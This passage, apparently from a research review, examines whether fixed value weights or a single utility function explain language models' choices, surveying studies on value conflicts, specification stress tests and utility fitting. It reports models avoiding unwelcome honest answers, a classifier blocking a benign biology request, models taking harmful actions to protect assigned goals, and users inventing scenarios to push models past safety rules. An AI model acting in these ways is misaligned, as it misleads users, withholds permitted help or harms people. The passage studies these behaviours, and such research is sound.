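How a question is posed also affects the model's choice. A model may favour whichever option comes first, and *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) cites work in which priorities shifted between multiple-choice and open-ended answers. In open-ended tests, the model may also be unlikely to write one of the two responses. Huang and colleagues found that some prompts seldom produce an answer that is both safe and helpful.

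The KL penalty can also reverse a model's majority choice between settings, even when the weights and scores stay the same. With equal weights and β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of P over Q by about 2.7. If the reference model finds the two equally likely for nurses, the trained model gives P 73% of the time. If the reference model finds Q five times likelier for teenagers, the trained model gives P only 35% of the time. Ruling this out requires comparing the odds before and after reinforcement learning, which outsiders can seldom do. Most behavioural studies therefore show whether fixed weights describe a model's choices, but not whether fixed weights could have trained it.

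### Same request, opposite instructions

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, use a design close to the reversal test. They wrote requests that set two values against each other, such as one from a user who wants to knock down a wasp nest above the front door tonight. They then gave the model the same request with opposite instructions. One was to protect people from harm even if the answer became less complete, and the other was to give the fully useful answer even at some risk.

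Another language model, Kimi K2.6, scored from 0 to 100 how well each response preserved each of the two values. Che and Wu took the higher-scoring value as the one the response favored, and treated differences below 15 points as undecided. They studied ten values in five small open models.

Their main aim was to predict the outcome from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They found the direction in activation space that best separated the winners in each conflict, extracted what these directions had in common, and gave each value a constant loading λ on that shared direction. In the simplest version, the priority margin between values i and j is

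m = (λᵢ − λⱼ) × z,

where z is the position of the current activation along the shared direction. Suppose harmlessness has a loading of 0.4 and helpfulness −0.2. If z is 1, the margin is +0.6 and favours harmlessness. If z is −1, it is −0.6 and favours helpfulness. The loadings don't change, but z depends on the request, the instructions and the response, so the ranking can. (In the experiments, Che and Wu measure z relative to its average for the same pair of values and the same instructions.)

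To test the method, they left one pair of values out of the fitting and used the margin to predict when a model would violate its instructions on that pair. Given a random violation and a random non-violation, the margin ranked them correctly 69% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, where chance is 50%. When they included some examples from the pair, they could predict violations before the model started writing. In the three Qwen2.5 models, these predictions ranked a violation and a non-violation correctly 79% to 88% of the time, compared with 68% to 70% for a classifier that saw only the text. In one of those models, pushing the activations along the predicted direction moved the judged difference between the values by 42.8 points on average, while a random direction moved it by 3.2.

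This is modest evidence that something like a single scale helps settle conflicts inside these models. It doesn't support a constant ranking, and Che and Wu say a potential is "not a fixed priority assigned to a value". The scale also works less well for conflicts between protective values, such as fairness and privacy, than for conflicts with helpfulness or autonomy.

One control suggests that instructions barely change some priorities. It predicts violations using only which of two opposite instructions the model received. For three pairs of values, including honesty against wellbeing, this was nearly enough to predict violations in several models. Violations are that predictable only if they occur mostly under one of the instructions, as they do when a model favours the same value whatever it is told.

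Even when instructions reverse a model's choice, the reversal is weak evidence against fixed weights, because developers also reward models for following instructions. A fixed weighted sum of helpfulness, safety and instruction-following could favour the cautious answer under one instruction and the full answer under the other, since the instruction-following score changes with the prompt. The nurse and teenager example avoids this problem because nobody tells the model which value to put first.

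### Priorities that form a loop

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, represent a model's priorities as a graph. Each value or instruction is a point, and an arrow runs from one to another if the model favours the first when they conflict in a given context. The paper is conceptual, so it tests no models, and it leaves open how to measure which side a model favours.

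An arrow can change direction between contexts. For example, a model may put creativity above factual accuracy for a novelist but do the opposite for a researcher. As in the reversal test, this is a problem only for fixed weights. Arrows can also form a loop within one context, with harmlessness above honesty, honesty above privacy, and privacy above harmlessness. A loop is a more serious problem because no three numbers can satisfy a > b > c > a.

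A loop would refute the more interesting idea that one number per outcome explains the model's choices whatever the question, but it wouldn't refute the single-function claim. An experimenter looks for a loop by asking three questions, each offering a different pair of options, and a reward function can score the same option differently in each question. If all three options are possible answers to one prompt, the policy gives each a probability, and probabilities can't form a loop.

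Tang and colleagues also warn that when a model's priorities depend on context, a user can invent a situation in which one of the model's values seems to require breaking a safety rule. They suggest that models check such claims against trusted outside sources before acting. Any reward whose weights depend on the prompt has the same weakness, because whoever writes the prompt can influence the weights. Fixed weights would remove that weakness, although an invented story could still distort the scores.

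### One specification, several readings

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested on a large scale whether a written specification makes models resolve conflicts alike. They drew random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had three models write requests that forced a choice between the values in each pair. In one request, a user needs a paragraph for a board meeting in 30 minutes saying that moving to the cloud will definitely cut costs by half, with no caveats.

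Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests. Claude Opus 4 then rated how strongly each answer favoured each value, on a scale from 0 to 6. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

Zhang and colleagues then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. Three models acted as judges, including o3, which was also one of the five. An answer counted as flagged if most of the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous:

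| Sample of 1,000 requests | At least one model flagged | All five models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

A specification may be flawed if five quite different answers all seem to break it. Zhang and colleagues found requests where complying would violate a safety principle and refusing would violate the instruction to assume good intentions.

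These results show disagreement between models, not reversals within a single model, so they don't test whether each model's weights are fixed. Two models could each apply fixed weights and still disagree because their weights differ.

The study is more relevant to the restricted form of the single-function claim, which requires the reward to come before the behaviour. All three judges read the same specification, yet Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48.1% of the answers, o3 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For example, o3 found a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change acceptable because it contained nothing false, while Claude Sonnet 4 objected to the omissions. If developers used these judges as graders, each would supply a different reward function from the same specification.

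The specification also left large differences in quality unscored. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some only refused, while others also suggested safer ways to stay protected, but the judges passed them all. The judges found nothing in the specification that put a number on this difference, as a reward would have to do.

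### Shifts and stability in everyday dilemmas

Some studies rank a model's values directly. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) gave ten models a standard psychological questionnaire that describes people with various values, and compared the results with the values the models expressed in concrete conflicts. In the conflicts, the models tended to give less priority to abstract values concerned with society as a whole, and more to practical and personal ones, than they had on the questionnaire.

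One set of weights might account for this apparent reversal, because the options in the two settings differ. The model can endorse a description of someone who believes in equal opportunity without giving anything up, but it has to give something up when principles conflict. Still, the study shows that a questionnaire is a poor way to estimate the weights.

*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) found more stability when it tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash on dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. All three models put exploration and personal growth above benevolence and connection on every forum. Fixed weights would produce this ranking, but so would weights that vary between forums without changing the order. For example, a model that weighted growth 1.2 times as much as connection on one forum and 3 times as much on another would put growth first on both.

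### One number for each outcome

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that a single function can describe a model's choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent.

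They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that the language model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts the scaled difference into a probability using the normal distribution. With averages of 1.0 and 0.4 and variances of 0.5 each, the model prefers x 73% of the time.

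The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a loop, whereas random answers would produce loops in 25%. GPT-4o's estimated utilities also stayed much the same when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, changed the option labels or placed the questions after long software logs.

This is much better evidence than defining a reward from behaviour one already has. The fitted model uses only 1,000 numbers to predict choices between the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, including pairs not used to fit it. Larger language models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes, as expected-utility theory requires.

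But the fit isn't evidence for or against fixed weights, because the method fits a separate number to each outcome and doesn't break that number down into helpfulness, safety or any other signal. The fit also doesn't answer the objection about lexical priorities. That objection concerns what developers want, and a model can have coherent preferences that differ from its developer's.

A good fit also doesn't show that developers trained the model on the fitted function. No developer would have chosen some of these utilities. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that large models have similar utilities because their pretraining data overlaps. They also warn against confusing a reward model with a language model's own values.

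Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) give an example of this gap between reward and preference in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform them. The models chose shorter tasks for tedious work, such as alphabetizing lists, than for creative work. They also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, even if it would help. A length penalty or a reward for pleasing users may have contributed, but probably no one set out to reward either habit.

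### Where the fitted utilities stop working

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether utilities affect anything beyond such choices. They repeated the fitting with seven newer models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition in which a sponsor would fund some outcome if the entry won.

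If utility worked as an incentive, a model should write better when the promised outcome is one it ranks highly. Judges who couldn't see the promises compared the results:

| What differed between the two prompts | Share of comparisons won by the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of low-ranked | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort instead of none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
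| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could detect it. An equally imaginary promise to fund something harmful did make the writing worse, so the first result is hard to explain by saying that a model has no reason to work for a promise that isn't credible. Zhou and Ackerman's results therefore show that the fitted function, which predicts which outcome a model will pick from a list, isn't a quantity that the model maximizes in all its work.

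Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, challenge the idea of a single function even for simple judgements. They gave six models a description of a person and asked about that person's preferences among flights, apartments and hotels. For some questions, the models had to state the most the person would pay for one item. For others, they saw two items with listed prices and had to say how far one price would have to change before the person was indifferent between them.

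One utility function should fit both kinds of answer. If a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $300 for one flight and $360 for another, and both cost $250, raising the price of the better flight by $60 should make the traveller indifferent. If the model's answer is $100 instead, no pair of utilities fits all three answers. The best compromise values the flights at about $287 and $373, which leaves every answer off by about $13. Ford and colleagues repeated each question to average out random variation and still found large disagreements, particularly between the two kinds of question.

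Their results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can rank options without loops and still be inconsistent about how far apart they are. Training depends on those distances as well as on the order. Ford and colleagues note that developers also turn language models' judgements into scalar rewards, but did not test those systems. Since the models were judging for someone else, the inconsistency may not extend to their own preferences.

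*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found greater consistency in a narrower setting. When several models chose between investment portfolios, their trade-offs between risk and return resembled those of a textbook rational investor. The study leaves open whether the same preferences would govern longer reasoning or choices outside investment. So a single function describes models' choices well within one kind of question, but less well across different kinds.

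### Whether absolute limits hold

A tester could repeat a forbidden request, raising the benefit of violating the rule each time, to see whether a model treats the rule as absolute or weighs it against that benefit. The violation rate should stay at zero if the rule is absolute, however large the benefit, and should rise with the benefit if the model is weighing the two.

Such a test can show that a model will break a principle for enough gain on another, but it can't prove that the model never will. After a thousand trials without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. That rate might be acceptable for a rule about tone, but not for one about weapons.

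The stress tests by Zhang and colleagues offer only indirect evidence, from models that developers have since replaced. The 1.1% and 5.1% in the table cover the whole specification and include ambiguous cases, so they aren't violation rates for absolute limits. One judge objected to an answer only because it gave financial information without a disclaimer. The tests also included few dangerous requests, because the models that wrote the requests had safeguards that blocked many of them.

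The models did refuse outright more often on the most sensitive topics, which were chemical risks for OpenAI's models and biological risks for Claude Opus 4. This pattern is equally consistent with an absolute limit and a large penalty. Zhang and colleagues attribute Claude Opus 4's refusals to a separate classifier, so they are weak evidence of what the model itself had learned from its reward. The classifier also blocked a request for a plan to study synthetic biology, although the request posed no weapons risk.

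A low violation rate in chat may not carry over to other kinds of work. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* presents models with a conflict in which they can protect an assigned goal only by causing harm, and keeps that conflict the same while changing the format from a one-token answer to several rounds of tool use. Varying the stakes within the same design would show whether a model that always respects a limit in multiple-choice questions breaks it when the stakes are high enough and it can act.
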